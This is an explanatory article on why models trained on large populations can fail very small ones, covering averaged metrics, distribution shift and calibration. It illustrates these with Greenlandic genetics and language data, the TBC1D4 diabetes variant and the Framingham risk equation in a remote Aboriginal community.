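# How models trained on large populations perform for very small ones

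## How a good average can hide a failed group

Machine-learning models now estimate patients' risks of disease, predict traits from DNA, transcribe speech, translate text and answer questions. Nearly all of them learn from large populations because the data come from big hospitals, national collections of DNA and health records, and the English-language web. Developers then usually summarize a model's performance as an average over everyone in a test. Some communities, with anywhere from a few hundred to some hundreds of thousands of members, are so small that random samples of people or text contain almost nothing from them. Greenlandic, the Inuit language that is official in Greenland, has about 57,000 speakers. A model can fail every one of them and still have an excellent average, mostly because they make up too little of the test to change it much.

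### What a test covers

A model generalizes if it performs well on cases it did not learn from. A flexible model can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its training data and so looks better than it is. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using the records of 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They built models to predict death from fourteen variables, ten of which were pure noise, and scored each model on the same patients it had learned from. A model that used all the data scored 0.815, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models built from small samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1, and their scores were generally much too high.

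Developers split a dataset at random, fit the model to one part and test it on the other, or use a more data-efficient variant of this method. This is internal validation, which tests the model on the population that supplied the training data. Collins and colleagues object when researchers call the test part "independent", since both parts come from one source. That objection is decisive for small communities. If a dataset of 100,000 people includes 100 members of a minority, a random 80/20 split puts about 80 of them in the training data and about 20 in the test. If the dataset includes no members of the group, the model learns nothing about them, and the test cannot reveal this.

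Transporting a model means using it in a population other than the one its developers built it on. Evidence that this will work has to come from external validation, which tests the finished model on people from another place or population. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review from 2022, distinguishes tests of reproducibility, on patients much like the original ones, from tests of transportability, on patients whose characteristics and outcomes differ. Testing a model at a second hospital in the same city mostly checks reproducibility, which is easier to achieve.

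### The weighted average

An aggregate metric is one score averaged over everyone in a test. Accuracy is the familiar case: give each person a 1 if the model was right and a 0 if it was wrong, then take the mean. Any metric that is a mean over individuals splits exactly into the scores of the groups:

$$M = \sum_g w_g\, m_g, \qquad w_g = \frac{n_g}{n}$$

Here $m_g$ is the average score within group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of its members in the test, and $n$ is the size of the whole test. The weights $w_g$ add up to 1.

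Overall accuracy weights each group by its share of the test, so a group that makes up 0.1% of the test has little effect on it. If a model that was right for 95% of people, both inside and outside the group, began to fail every member of the group, its overall accuracy would drop from 95% to 94.905%. The largest possible drop is 0.1 percentage points, for a model that was right about everybody to begin with.

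The average can even rise. If the change that ruined the model for the small group also raised accuracy for everyone else from 95% to 95.1%, overall accuracy would rise slightly, to 95.005%, and a developer who picks models by average score would pick this one.

Training follows much the same weights, because it usually reduces an average error. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the effect in language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. A fact's expected correction to the model is proportional to how often the fact appears, and corrections from common material tend to overwrite those from rare material. The rare material also counts least in the test, and often does not count at all. The paper points out that the standard tests of language models draw heavily on human exams and Wikipedia trivia, so local histories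 or indigenous knowledge of plants are practically absent and their weight in the formula, $w_g$, is effectively zero.

The obvious remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting each group's score separately. Worst-group performance, the worst of these scores, is the strictest summary. Both require records of who belongs to which group, which hospitals often do not keep, and enough people from each group in the test set for its score to be reliable.

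For a real tiny population, 0.1% is a generous weight. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion. If someone drew 100,000 people at random from the whole world, the expected number of Greenlandic speakers among them would be

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{57{,}000}{8{,}200{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7$$

About half of such samples would contain no Greenlandic speakers. A sample would need more than 14 million people to include 100 speakers on average.

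Small languages are also scarce in web text. Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages is widely used to train language models, publishes the share of each language that its software can detect. Its *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) lists Greenlandic at 0.0009% of a 2025 crawl. Danish has nearly 500 times as much. Some languages, such as Buginese, from the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, have no figure because the software cannot recognize them.

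### How populations differ

Rarity matters more when a small population differs from the large one, because what a model learns from the majority may then not work for the minority. A difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. There are several kinds of shift, and they harm performance in different ways.

Sometimes a small population differs from the training population only in its inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose developers built a model in a young city to predict hip fractures from age, and doctors now use it on an island where a third of the people are over eighty. If an 85-year-old runs the same risk in both places, the rule that links age to fractures holds on the island too. The model may still do badly there because it saw few 85-year-olds and had to extrapolate, but data on 85-year-olds from anywhere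 would help to repair it.

In other cases, called label shift, the outcome is more or less common, but the people who have it look the same. Suppose 80% of people with some infection cough, and 10% of people without it do. A cough then multiplies the odds of infection by eight in any population where those two percentages hold. In a city where 1% of people have the infection, a cough raises the odds from 1:99 to 8:99, which is a risk of 7.5%. In a village where 10% have it, a cough raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, a risk of 47%. A model trained in the city would give a coughing villager a risk of 7.5%, which is dangerously low. The model is right about how much a cough raises the odds, but it starts from the wrong odds, and a single correction to them fixes every prediction.

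The third possibility is that the same inputs mean something different in the small group. Suppose the village has the city's infection rate of 1%, but smoke from wood stoves makes 80% of villagers cough, whether or not they are infected. A cough is then no evidence of infection, and every villager's risk is 1%. The model trained on the city still assigns a risk of 7.5% to villagers who cough and 0.2% to those who don't. Raising the model's starting odds makes its estimates better for villagers who don't cough but worse for those who do. The same problem occurs in language. The Danish word *gift* means "poison" or "married", which a model won't learn from English text, however much it sees.

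The smoky village is the only case in which the model is wrong about how much evidence of infection a cough provides. But the probability of infection given a cough changes under label shift as well. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) therefore treat covariate shift as the one simple case in which the probability of the outcome, given the inputs, stays the same across groups. Correcting for label shift requires one number, the local rate of the outcome, whereas correcting for a change of meaning requires local examples of inputs together with outcomes, which are scarce in a tiny population.

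The kind of shift can differ between tasks even within the same population, so it has to be determined from data. Pfohl and colleagues used a large U.S. census survey to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and whether a person has public health insurance. They compared models given each person's race and ethnicity with models that were not. If people with identical inputs had identical chances regardless of group, the extra information would be useless. It improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group but helped much less with income.

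### Ranking people and getting their risks right

A model that outputs risks can fail in two separate ways, which medical researchers call poor discrimination and poor calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who will have an outcome above those who will not. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed rates. The example below uses five people and a model that predicts heart attacks. Each person's "true risk" is the heart attack rate among a great many people just like them.

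| Person | Predicted risk | True risk | Had a heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | no |
| B | 2% | 20% | no |
| C | 3% | 30% | no |
| D | 6% | 60% | yes |
| E | 8% | 80% | yes |

The usual measure of discrimination is the c statistic, also called AUROC. Among all pairs of one person with the outcome and one without, it is the share in which the model gave the higher risk to the person with the outcome. The model ranks all six such pairs here correctly, so it scores a perfect 1. But every predicted risk is ten times too low. The predicted risks add up to 0.2 heart attacks, and two happened. If doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 10%, they will treat nobody in this group.

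Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point about ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. Dividing all its predictions by 100 would not change the AUROC, but the model would then advise against advanced surgery for women who almost certainly have cancer. The real ADNEX had a milder form of this problem in an external validation on 894 women, where its AUROC was a very good 0.91 but there were 23% more malignant tumors than it had predicted. Recalibration, which adjusts predicted risks to fit local rates while keeping most of the model, brought the predictions closer to the actual outcomes. The standard method does not change the ranking, so it cannot improve discrimination.

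In the village with more infection, the city's cough model would still rank people well, but its risk estimates would be far off. In the smoky village, its ranking would be worthless too. However, a model can have a low AUROC even when the relation it learned is correct. Age separates high risks from low ones well in a town of mixed ages but poorly in a nursing home where everyone is about 85, even if the model has the effect of age exactly right. Pfohl and colleagues show more generally that when groups differ in their inputs or outcomes, even the best possible model will usually score differently on them. They suggest reweighting the overall population to resemble the group and then comparing scores, which can reveal how much of a gap comes from the mix of people. This comparison can miss a poor fit, so it supplements each group's plain score rather than replacing it.

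An average over the whole population can hide both kinds of failure in a small group. AUROC is a mean over pairs made up of one person with the outcome and one without, so a group that makes up 0.1% of each takes part in about 0.2% of the pairs and can lower the score by at most 0.002. For calibration, suppose a model predicts a 5% risk for each of 100,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a small group. The prediction is right for the majority, but half of the small group have the outcome. The predictions imply 5,000 cases in total and 5,045 occur, so a tenfold error for the group appears as an overall excess of 0.9%.

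### Few people, few data, few events

"Small" can mean several things, and language researchers define it especially loosely. A low-resource language is one with little usable digital text or speech. In *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021), Hämäläinen complained that nobody in the field had ever defined the term, and listed papers that applied it to Chinese, Japanese and Dutch. Hellina Nigatu and colleagues read 150 papers on such languages for *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024). They found that a lack of data was the most common criterion, though the papers disagreed on what kind of data was missing. Some papers used the number of speakers, and others the lack of software or trained linguists.

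A large group of people can still have little data. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) notes that Javanese is a low-resource language with some 83 million speakers. A random sample of 100,000 people from around the world would include about a thousand of them. Javanese lacks text in a form that developers can use, but in principle someone could collect it.

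Communities of similar size can have very different amounts of data. Faroese has roughly as many speakers as Greenlandic but, by Common Crawl's figures, five times the share of the web. Cherokee is endangered, with about 2,000 speakers, while Greenlandic is the language of a government. Even so, Nigatu and colleagues report that the language catalogue *Ethnologue* ranks Cherokee higher for digital support. But a community of a few thousand can run out of people to contribute data, a limit that Javanese does not face.

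Medical models have a further shortage of data because they learn about a disease from the people who get it. Health records for all 57,000 speakers of Greenlandic would be a sizable dataset by most standards, but if one person in 10,000 develops a disease each year, the records would contain only five or six new cases a year.

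## Polygenic scores and genetic diagnosis in Greenland

A polygenic score predicts a trait, such as cholesterol level or diabetes risk, by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Researchers have trained most of these scores on people of European ancestry. Greenland is a good place to test them in a very small population because geneticists have studied almost 6,000 Greenlanders, an unusually large share of the population.

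### How a polygenic score works

Human genomes differ at millions of positions, and geneticists call each difference a variant. People have two copies of almost all their DNA, one from each parent, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of any variant. A variant's frequency is the share of copies in a population that carry it, so a variant found in 17 of every 100 copies of a gene has a frequency of 17%.

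Building a score starts with a genome-wide association study. Researchers measure a trait and read the DNA of many people, often hundreds of thousands, and test the variants one at a time. For each variant they estimate how much the trait changes with every extra copy, which is the variant's effect size. Among millions of tests, many variants would look important by luck, so the usual threshold is very strict: a variant with no real association should pass it less than once in 20 million tries. Researchers then decide which variants to keep, or shrink the less reliable effects toward zero, and add everything up:

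$$S_i = \sum_k \hat\beta_k\, x_{ik}$$

Here $x_{ik}$ is the number of copies of variant $k$ that person $i$ carries, and $\hat\beta_k$ is the variant's estimated effect. Suppose three variants change cholesterol by +0.20, −0.10 and +0.05 mmol/l per copy. Someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third has a score of 2 × 0.20 − 0.10 = +0.30 mmol/l. Real scores work the same way with hundreds of variants, or more than a million.

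The usual measure of a score's accuracy is $R^2$, the share of the differences in a trait between people that the score accounts for. Values of a few percent are normal. $R^2$ depends on how closely the score and the trait rise and fall together. Like the c statistic, it therefore cannot be used to detect a score that is too high for everyone.

### Why scores lose accuracy in other populations

One cause is that variants differ in frequency between populations. A variant with effect $\beta$ and frequency $p$ accounts for $2p(1-p)\beta^2$ of a trait's variance, which is $0.5\beta^2$ at a frequency of 50% and $0.095\beta^2$ at 5%. A variant that contributes a lot to prediction in one population can therefore contribute very little in another, even if each copy has the same biological effect.

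Correlations between neighbouring variants also differ between populations. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so variants that lie close together tend to be inherited together. An association study often picks out a neighbour of the variant that affects the trait, and that neighbour is a good stand-in only where the two usually occur together. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, give the example of a squared correlation between the two of 0.8 in the training population and 0.6 in a new one. The stand-in then explains 25% less of the trait's variation in the new population.

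A variant that is absent from the training population gets no weight, however large its effect. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) found this problem in a score for counts of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. A variant called Duffy-null is strongly associated with neutrophil counts in people of African ancestry, but it is so rare in white British people that a score trained on them did not include it. Among patients in Los Angeles, the score rose slightly with genetic distance from the white British training population, while actual counts fell slightly.

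Wang and colleagues worked out how much of the lost accuracy comes from differences between populations in the frequencies of genetic variants and the correlations between them. They trained scores for five traits and three diseases on 313,284 people of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a British health database, and tested them on other participants.

| Ancestry of the people tested | Accuracy relative to Europeans | Share of the loss due to frequencies and correlations |
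|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 72% | 37% |
| East Asian | 64% | 57% |
| African | 24% | 86% |

The last column averages only the traits for which accuracy fell significantly. Wang and colleagues also simulated traits in which every variant had the same effect in everyone, and the scores still lost more than half their accuracy in people of African ancestry. A large loss is therefore poor evidence that genes work differently in different peoples. But their analysis used only variants with a frequency above 1% in all the groups, so it left out variants that the training population lacks, which matter a great deal in Greenland. All the participants also lived in Britain, so their environments were probably more alike than those of people on different continents.

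The table groups people by ancestry, but Ding and colleagues estimated accuracy for each person. They trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 white British people, applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles, and measured each patient's genetic distance from the training data. The average correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.95. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because their accuracy figures come from a model in which distance largely determines the uncertainty. However, they found nearly the same pattern when they grouped patients by distance and compared the height scores with measured heights.

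Even among patients of European ancestry, the score was 14% less accurate for the most distant tenth than for the closest tenth. Its accuracy for that most distant tenth was about the same as for the closest tenth of Hispanic and Latino patients. Reporting accuracy separately for each ancestry group therefore still averages over people for whom the score works quite unequally.

### Greenland's genomes

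*Genetic architecture in Greenland is shaped by demography, structure and selection* (Stæger, Andersen and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of Greenlandic DNA so far, used health surveys and DNA from 5,996 Greenlanders, a number equal to 14% of Greenland's adults. The researchers had whole genomes for 448 people, chosen by where they lived and without regard to their health. For the other 5,548, they used a cheaper chip that reads selected positions, then inferred the missing variants from whole genomes that share the same stretches of DNA, a method called imputation. Adding the 448 Greenlandic genomes to an international reference set let them reliably infer 1.7 million more variants, 0.7 million of them common. Without local genomes, a polygenic score would be missing many of its inputs, even if its weights were right.

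The ancestors of today's Inuit Greenlanders arrived from Arctic Canada less than 1,000 years ago. Stæger and colleagues estimate that their effective population size around that time was below 300, meaning that chance changed the frequencies of their genetic variants as fast as it would in an idealized population of fewer than 300 people who mated at random.

Such a bottleneck leaves a population with fewer variants, but makes many of those that remain common. In a group of 300 people, a variant that one person carries in a single copy has a frequency of 1 in 600. Most variants that rare soon die out, but a few drift up to 10% or 20%, which would be nearly impossible among millions of people. About 74% of the single-letter variants in Inuit DNA from Greenland have a frequency of at least 5%, compared with 37–43% in Nigerian, British and Han Chinese samples. People everywhere carry about the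 same total number of newer, mutated versions, so there is no reason to expect Greenlanders to have more genetic disease overall. They have different diseases, and single variants more often play a large part in them.

This allows even a small study to find many strong genetic associations. Stæger and colleagues looked at 13 metabolic traits, including height, cholesterol and diabetes, and counted the associations that explained more than 1% of the variation in a trait. They found 16 in Greenland and 7 in much larger European studies. Eight of the Greenlandic associations involved variants specific to the Arctic. One of these variants, in the gene *LDLR*, explains 10.5% of the variation in LDL ("bad") cholesterol, compared with 3.3% for the strongest European variant for any of the traits.

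They then tested European polygenic scores for the 13 traits. The table gives the average $R^2$ relative to that of Europeans in UK Biobank, with standard errors.

| People tested | European scores | With Arctic variants added |
|---|---|---|
| Danes | 1.03 ± 0.11 | |
| All Greenlandic participants | 0.46 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.22 |
| Greenlanders with only Inuit ancestry | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 0.99 ± 0.34 |

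The Danish figure suggests that age doesn't explain the lower accuracy in Greenland. The Greenlandic participants were on average almost 20 years younger than those in UK Biobank, but the Danes were just as young and had taken part in a similar survey, and the scores worked as well for them as for UK Biobank's Europeans. Most Greenlanders have some European ancestry, about a quarter of the genome on average. *Uncovering the Genetic History of the Present-Day Greenlandic Population* puts the share of people with any at over 80%, so those in the bottom row are a minority within an already tiny population.

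### How good is the repair?

Stæger and colleagues conclude that adding the Arctic variants brings overall accuracy up to the European level. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the original loss. For Greenlanders with only Inuit ancestry, the 95% confidence interval (about two standard errors to either side) runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.7. The improvement across the 13 traits is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

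The errors are so wide because a few traits improved enormously. With the Arctic variants, the diabetes score explained 6.6% of the variation in Greenlanders with only Inuit ancestry, compared with 1.4% in UK Biobank. That is a ratio of 4.7. If 0.99 is a plain average over 13 traits, the other twelve average

$$\frac{13 \times 0.99 - 4.7}{12} \approx 0.68$$

Three of those twelve scores, for LDL cholesterol, total cholesterol and blood glucose two hours after a sugary drink, also beat the European level. The remaining nine must then average less than 0.6. The overall average of 0.99 therefore combines four scores that work better than in Europeans with nine that together work much worse, so it is misleading for a doctor who wants to predict one of those nine traits.

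The team also tested the improved scores on the same people it had used to choose nearly all the added variants. It picked those variants because they explained more than 1% of the variation in a trait in the association study of the 5,996 participants. The exception, a variant in the gene *SI*, came from earlier research. The team describes no separate test group in the paper's methods and states in the reporting summary that it did no replication experiments. Picking the largest estimates favours variants whose effects chance has exaggerated, and testing on the same people then makes the scores look more accurate than they are, as with the trauma models in the previous section. The bias is probably much smaller here, since the team added only a handful of variants. The confidence interval for the *LDLR* variant runs from 8.9% to 12.3%, so its effect is certainly large, but the estimate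 for a variant that barely passed the 1% cutoff is less reliable. The figures of 0.46 and 0.40 don't have this problem, because the European weights came from other people.

Polygenic scores can also be too high or too low on average for a whole population, which these numbers don't measure. Ding and colleagues found that for 30 of their 84 traits, scores shifted with genetic distance in the opposite direction from the trait. Comparing a Greenlander's score with European scores could therefore put a person at low risk in the high-risk group, or the reverse. For this reason, Lin, Andersen and colleagues (2024) avoided polygenic scores in *Analysis of admixed Greenlandic siblings*, which tested whether genes contribute to average differences between Inuit and Europeans. They compared 1,474 pairs of siblings with mixed ancestry, who inherit slightly different shares of Inuit DNA by chance but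 usually grow up in similar surroundings. Inuit ancestry was associated with a lower genetic contribution to six of 26 measures, including body mass index. They found no difference for height, cholesterol or the markers of blood sugar control.

### Finding the cause of a rare disease

Doctors also use genomes to look for the single variant behind a rare inherited disease. Healthy people carry many variants that look as if they should disable a gene, so doctors need a way to rule most of them out. The standard argument is that a variant common in a population can't cause a severe disease that is rare there. Software therefore removes every variant above a chosen frequency in public databases, and a specialist examines the rest.

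Stæger and colleagues applied this filter to people from four populations. They removed variants with a frequency above 0.1% in any population in gnomAD, a large public database of human genomes, and counted the remaining gene-disabling variants. These were presumably harmless, so each one was a false lead. Greenlanders had 12.3 on average, Nigerians 4.4, Han Chinese 3.4 and British people 2.9. The difference comes from variants that are common in Greenland but rare in or absent from gnomAD, so the filter does not remove them.

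When the team also used the 448 Greenlandic genomes as a reference, the average fell from 12.3 to 1.5. This test was fairer than the test of the polygenic scores because the team left out each person's own genome when filtering that person's variants. For Greenlanders with only Inuit ancestry, the average fell from 13.3 to 1.3, though the sample included only 31 such people. A few hundred genomes gave a large practical gain, but outside researchers need approval from Greenland's research ethics committee to use them.

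The comparison with Britain does not show that diagnosis is now easier in Greenland, because the British genomes did not get an extra local filter. The panel is also so small that the 0.1% limit removes any variant that even one other participant carries, including a relative. The other 447 people have 894 copies of each gene, so a variant that appears once among them has a frequency of 0.11%.

Filtering out common variants could discard the cause of a recessive disease, which develops only in people with two copies of a variant. Variants in the genes *ATP8B1* and *PCCB* cause a liver disease and a metabolic disorder that are often fatal, and their frequencies in Greenland reach several percent. Greenland offers all pregnant women a test for both. A doctor who excluded every variant with a frequency above 0.1% in Greenlandic data would discard these variants from a sick child's results. Stæger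 and colleagues note that doctors can adjust the limit to how common a disease is locally, which seems essential in a population with such a bottleneck.

Where a patient comes from within Greenland also matters, because the frequencies of both variants vary greatly between regions that had little contact until two or three generations ago. The liver disease, for example, is more common in East Greenland. Both variants are less than 1,000 years old and seem to have arisen in Greenland. As people move and have children with partners from other regions, fewer children should inherit two copies of either variant, so the team expects both diseases to become rarer.

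### The *TBC1D4* diabetes variant

The Arctic variant with the clearest consequences for ordinary medical care is in *TBC1D4*, a gene that helps muscles take up glucose. Moltke, Grarup and colleagues (2014) discovered it in Greenlanders and described it in *A common Greenlandic TBC1D4 variant confers muscle insulin resistance*. Its frequency in Greenland is 17%, and 3.8% of people there have two copies. According to *Physical activity attenuates postprandial hyperglycaemia in homozygous TBC1D4 loss-of-function mutation carriers*, having two copies multiplies the odds of type 2 diabetes by about 10. That paper attributes more than 10% of type 2 diabetes in Greenland to the variant, and the review *Heterogeneity in the development of diabetes-related complications* gives 15%. The variant is practically absent from Europe, so no European study could have given it a weight.

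After a meal, insulin normally causes muscle cells to move glucose transporters to their surface, where the transporters let glucose in. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TBC1D4-Related Monogenic Diabetes*, report that muscle with the variant has little or none of the long form of the *TBC1D4* protein and fewer transporters. Glucose then stays in the blood after eating, while the level before breakfast can look fairly normal. Two hours after a standard glucose drink, blood glucose averages 3.8 mmol/l higher in people with two copies of the variant than in others. The threshold for prediabetes on this test is 7.8 mmol/l.

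This matters because doctors often test for diabetes with a fasting glucose measurement or with HbA1c, which reflects average blood glucose over the past two or three months. Neither directly measures the peak after a meal. Manousaki, Kent and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Precision Medicine*, examined the consequences among Inuit in Canada and Alaska, where the variant is also common. The review *The importance of increasing population diversity in genetic studies* reports that 32% of carriers with diabetes or prediabetes in that study would have gone undiagnosed without the glucose drink test.

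Inuit also have higher HbA1c than Danes at the same glucose level, according to *The effect of diabetes and the common diabetogenic TBC1D4 p.Arg684Ter variant*. A cutoff that works in Denmark could therefore label some Inuit with normal glucose tolerance as diabetic, while still missing carriers of the TBC1D4 variant whose glucose rises mainly after meals. Moving the cutoff up or down would fix one error and worsen the other. One proposal is to test Inuit for the variant and give carriers the glucose drink test.

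A diagnosis can also change the treatment. Torben Hansen, one of the variant's discoverers, told sciencenews.dk that insulin is not effective for this type of diabetes because the muscles can't respond to it. No drug targets the defect yet, but exercise helps because working muscles can take up glucose without insulin. Doctors in Greenland already use the variant in diagnosis and treatment.

Wang, Ma and colleagues call diabetes from *TBC1D4* mutations relatively rare and suggest looking for it mainly in young patients with an unusual form of the disease. This makes sense for most of the world's doctors, but the advice would be far too narrow in Greenland, where about one person in 26 has two copies of such a mutation.

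### What an ancestry label leaves out

Greenland's population bottleneck left it with a few common variants that have large effects, which a small study could find and add to a score. Other small populations may not have such variants. In *Polygenic Scores of Cardiometabolic Risk Factors in American Indian Adults*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) studied 3,157 people from tribal communities in Arizona, Oklahoma and the Dakotas. Their association study of five blood fats and a marker of inflammation found only regions of the genome already known from other populations.

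Local data still improved the predictions. The team trained on 2,000 of the participants and tested on the other 1,157. Everyone with relatives in the study went into the training group, so that no family was in both. Scores from about 450,000 Europeans explained 5.0% of the variation on average, and adding data from the 2,000 American Indian participants raised this to 7.6%. For LDL cholesterol, a score from the 2,000 alone predicted better than the European score. This is better evidence than Greenland's that a small local sample improves predictions, because the effect sizes came from people other than those tested. The medical benefit was modest. Adding the blood-fat scores to the usual risk factors raised the c statistic for diabetes from 0.789 to 0.797, and did not significantly improve predictions of heart disease, stroke or high blood pressure.

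Training on more diverse data did not always help. For two of the blood fats, the only available multi-ancestry data came from non-European participants in UK Biobank, and scores trained on those data predicted almost nothing in American Indians. Sun and colleagues also note that a recent multi-ancestry study of blood fats included 1.65 million people, 350,000 of them non-European, but no American Indians.

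The same problem can occur within a single continent. Kamiza, Toure and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability of genetic risk scores in African populations*, tested scores on 2,598 Zulu people in Durban, South Africa, and 6,407 people from rural Ugandan villages. Both groups belong to large populations, but most genetic studies include few Africans. For LDL cholesterol in the Zulu group, a score trained on African Americans explained 8.14% of the variation, about five times as much as one trained on Europeans. But the African American score explained only 0.026% in the Ugandan group, so matching the broad ancestry label doesn't always solve the problem.

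Kamiza and colleagues chose the best-performing version of each score in the people they tested, which would inflate the results a little but can't account for a 300-fold gap. They suspect a mixture of genes and environment. Many of the score's variants differ in frequency between the two groups, and the groups also differ in age, body weight and whether they live in cities or villages. The study can't separate these causes. A Ugandan clinic that adopted the LDL score because it was "African" and had worked in Durban would have ranked its patients almost at random. The trait matters as well as the population. *Cross-Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* (Momin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven statistical methods for using scores across ancestries, and the ones that did best for height and body mass index were not the best for cholesterol.

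## A heart-risk equation in a remote Aboriginal community

Doctors usually estimate a patient's risk of a first heart attack with an equation before prescribing anything to prevent one. The best-known equations come from the Framingham Heart Study, which recruited its first participants, most of them white, in a Massachusetts town in 1948. Australia's guidelines recommended one of these equations until 2023. It has eight inputs, which makes it tiny by modern standards. Researchers have tested it in remote Aboriginal communities, disagreed in published papers about what its errors meant, and tried several ways to correct it.

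### From a risk to a prescription

The Australian guidelines used a version from 1991. Its inputs are age, sex, systolic blood pressure, total cholesterol, HDL ("good") cholesterol, smoking, diabetes, and whether an electrocardiogram shows signs of an enlarged heart. The output is the person's probability of developing cardiovascular disease (including coronary heart disease and stroke) within five years. A companion equation covers coronary heart disease alone.

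Australia's 2012 guideline classed a five-year cardiovascular risk above 15% as high, 10–15% as moderate, and anything less as low (Brown, Banks and colleagues, 2023, *Evidence supporting the choice of a new cardiovascular risk equation for Australia*). Doctors were to offer drugs to people at high risk but generally not to anyone else. Some patients skipped the calculation. For example, anyone over 60 with diabetes automatically counted as high risk. For the rest, treatment depended on whether the estimate exceeded a fixed cutoff, so the equation had to estimate the size of the risk accurately as well as rank patients correctly.

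### Sixty-eight heart events

Wang and Hoy (2005), in *Is the Framingham coronary heart disease absolute risk function applicable to Aboriginal people?*, tested the Framingham coronary equation in one remote community in Australia's Northern Territory. A kidney-disease screening program had examined 897 adults there between 1992 and 1995, more than 80% of the adult population. Wang and Hoy used hospital and death records to follow the 687 who had complete measurements and no history of coronary disease until the end of 2003. They found 68 first coronary events in 6,188 person-years (one person followed for one year is one person-year), or 11.0 per 1,000 person-years. The equation predicted 4.4 per 1,000, or about 27 events.

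The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of events that happened by the sum of everyone's predicted risks:

$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{68}{27.4} \approx 2.5$$

A ratio of 1 means that the predictions are right on average.

The ratio of 2.5 is, if anything, too low. The screening program had not recorded electrocardiogram results, so Wang and Hoy had to guess how common enlarged hearts were. They got 27.4 predicted events by assuming that enlarged hearts were ten times as common as in Framingham. If they were equally common, the equation predicts 24.7 events and the ratio is 2.8. The 202 people with incomplete measurements also had a higher rate of coronary events than those in the analysis, at 17.8 per 1,000 person-years.

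Suppose the equation gives a patient in this community a five-year risk of 7%. A doctor following the 2012 guideline would call this low and prescribe nothing. If the true risk is 2.5 times as high, it is 17.5%, which is above the guideline's 15% threshold, and the patient should be on medication. With the same error, any prediction between 6% and 15% would mean a true risk above the threshold. The guideline's threshold includes strokes, but Wang and Hoy counted only coronary events, so this example assumes a similar error for both.

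The average error of 2.5 itself covers very different errors by age and sex.

| Age | Women: observed / expected events | Ratio | Men: observed / expected events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 4 / 0.1 | about 30 | 5 / 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 35–44 | 9 / 1.5 | 6.0 | 9 / 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 45–54 | 10 / 4.4 | 2.3 | 9 / 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 55 and over | 15 / 4.8 | 3.1 | 7 / 4.9 | 1.4 |
| All | 38 / 10.7 | 3.6 | 30 / 16.7 | 1.8 |

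The most striking result, a rate 30 times the predicted one in women under 35, is based on four events. The expected number of events is also rounded. A reported 0.1 could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15, so the ratio could be anywhere from 27 to 80. The equation certainly predicted far too little risk for these women, but the figure of 30 is unreliable. The error also matters less for treatment than it seems to, because the observed rate still amounts to a five-year risk of under 2%. The threefold underestimate in women over 55 matters more. Their average five-year risk would have been about 7% at the predicted rate, but it was about 20% at the observed rate.

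Wang and Hoy (2003), in *Cardiovascular risk among urban Aboriginal people*, had already warned of a problem with the Framingham equations' risk estimates for women. The equations gave women in this community much lower risks than men at every age, but coronary disease turned out to be as common in women as in men.

Wang and Hoy offer two explanations for the underestimate. The usual risk factors may have different effects in this community, or the equation may lack factors that matter there, such as kidney disease, inflammation, low birth weight and poor access to preventive treatment. If the community differed only in having a higher starting risk, like the village with more infection in the first section, one correction would fix every prediction. The ratios in the table vary, so a higher starting risk is unlikely to be the only difference.

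### Was the ranking good enough?

Kinlay (2005), a vascular specialist in Boston, replied in a letter that the call for better equations "may miss the point". He thought the Framingham equation sorted people into higher and lower risk quite well, since observed and predicted rates both rose with age. He also doubted that a more exact number would help much. Doctors don't calculate risks for patients who already have heart disease, because all of them need treatment. In the study, 71% of the women and 84% of the men smoked, and Kinlay wanted more attention to the reasons, including jobs, food supply and people's control over their own lives.

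In their published reply, Wang and Hoy (2005) agreed about prevention for the whole community, but said that clinics also have to find the individuals who need drugs now. They thought too little was known to treat the entire community as very high risk. They also pointed out that some standard risk factors, including high total cholesterol and obesity, were less common there than among Australians in general. They argued that guidelines had to acknowledge the underestimate.

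Kinlay defended the equation's discrimination, while Wang and Hoy criticized its calibration, so their claims are compatible. Good discrimination, meaning that the equation ranks people correctly by risk, would be enough for a clinic that could treat only 50 people and chose the 50 with the highest scores. But Australian doctors were comparing each score with a fixed 15% threshold, and for that purpose Wang and Hoy were right.

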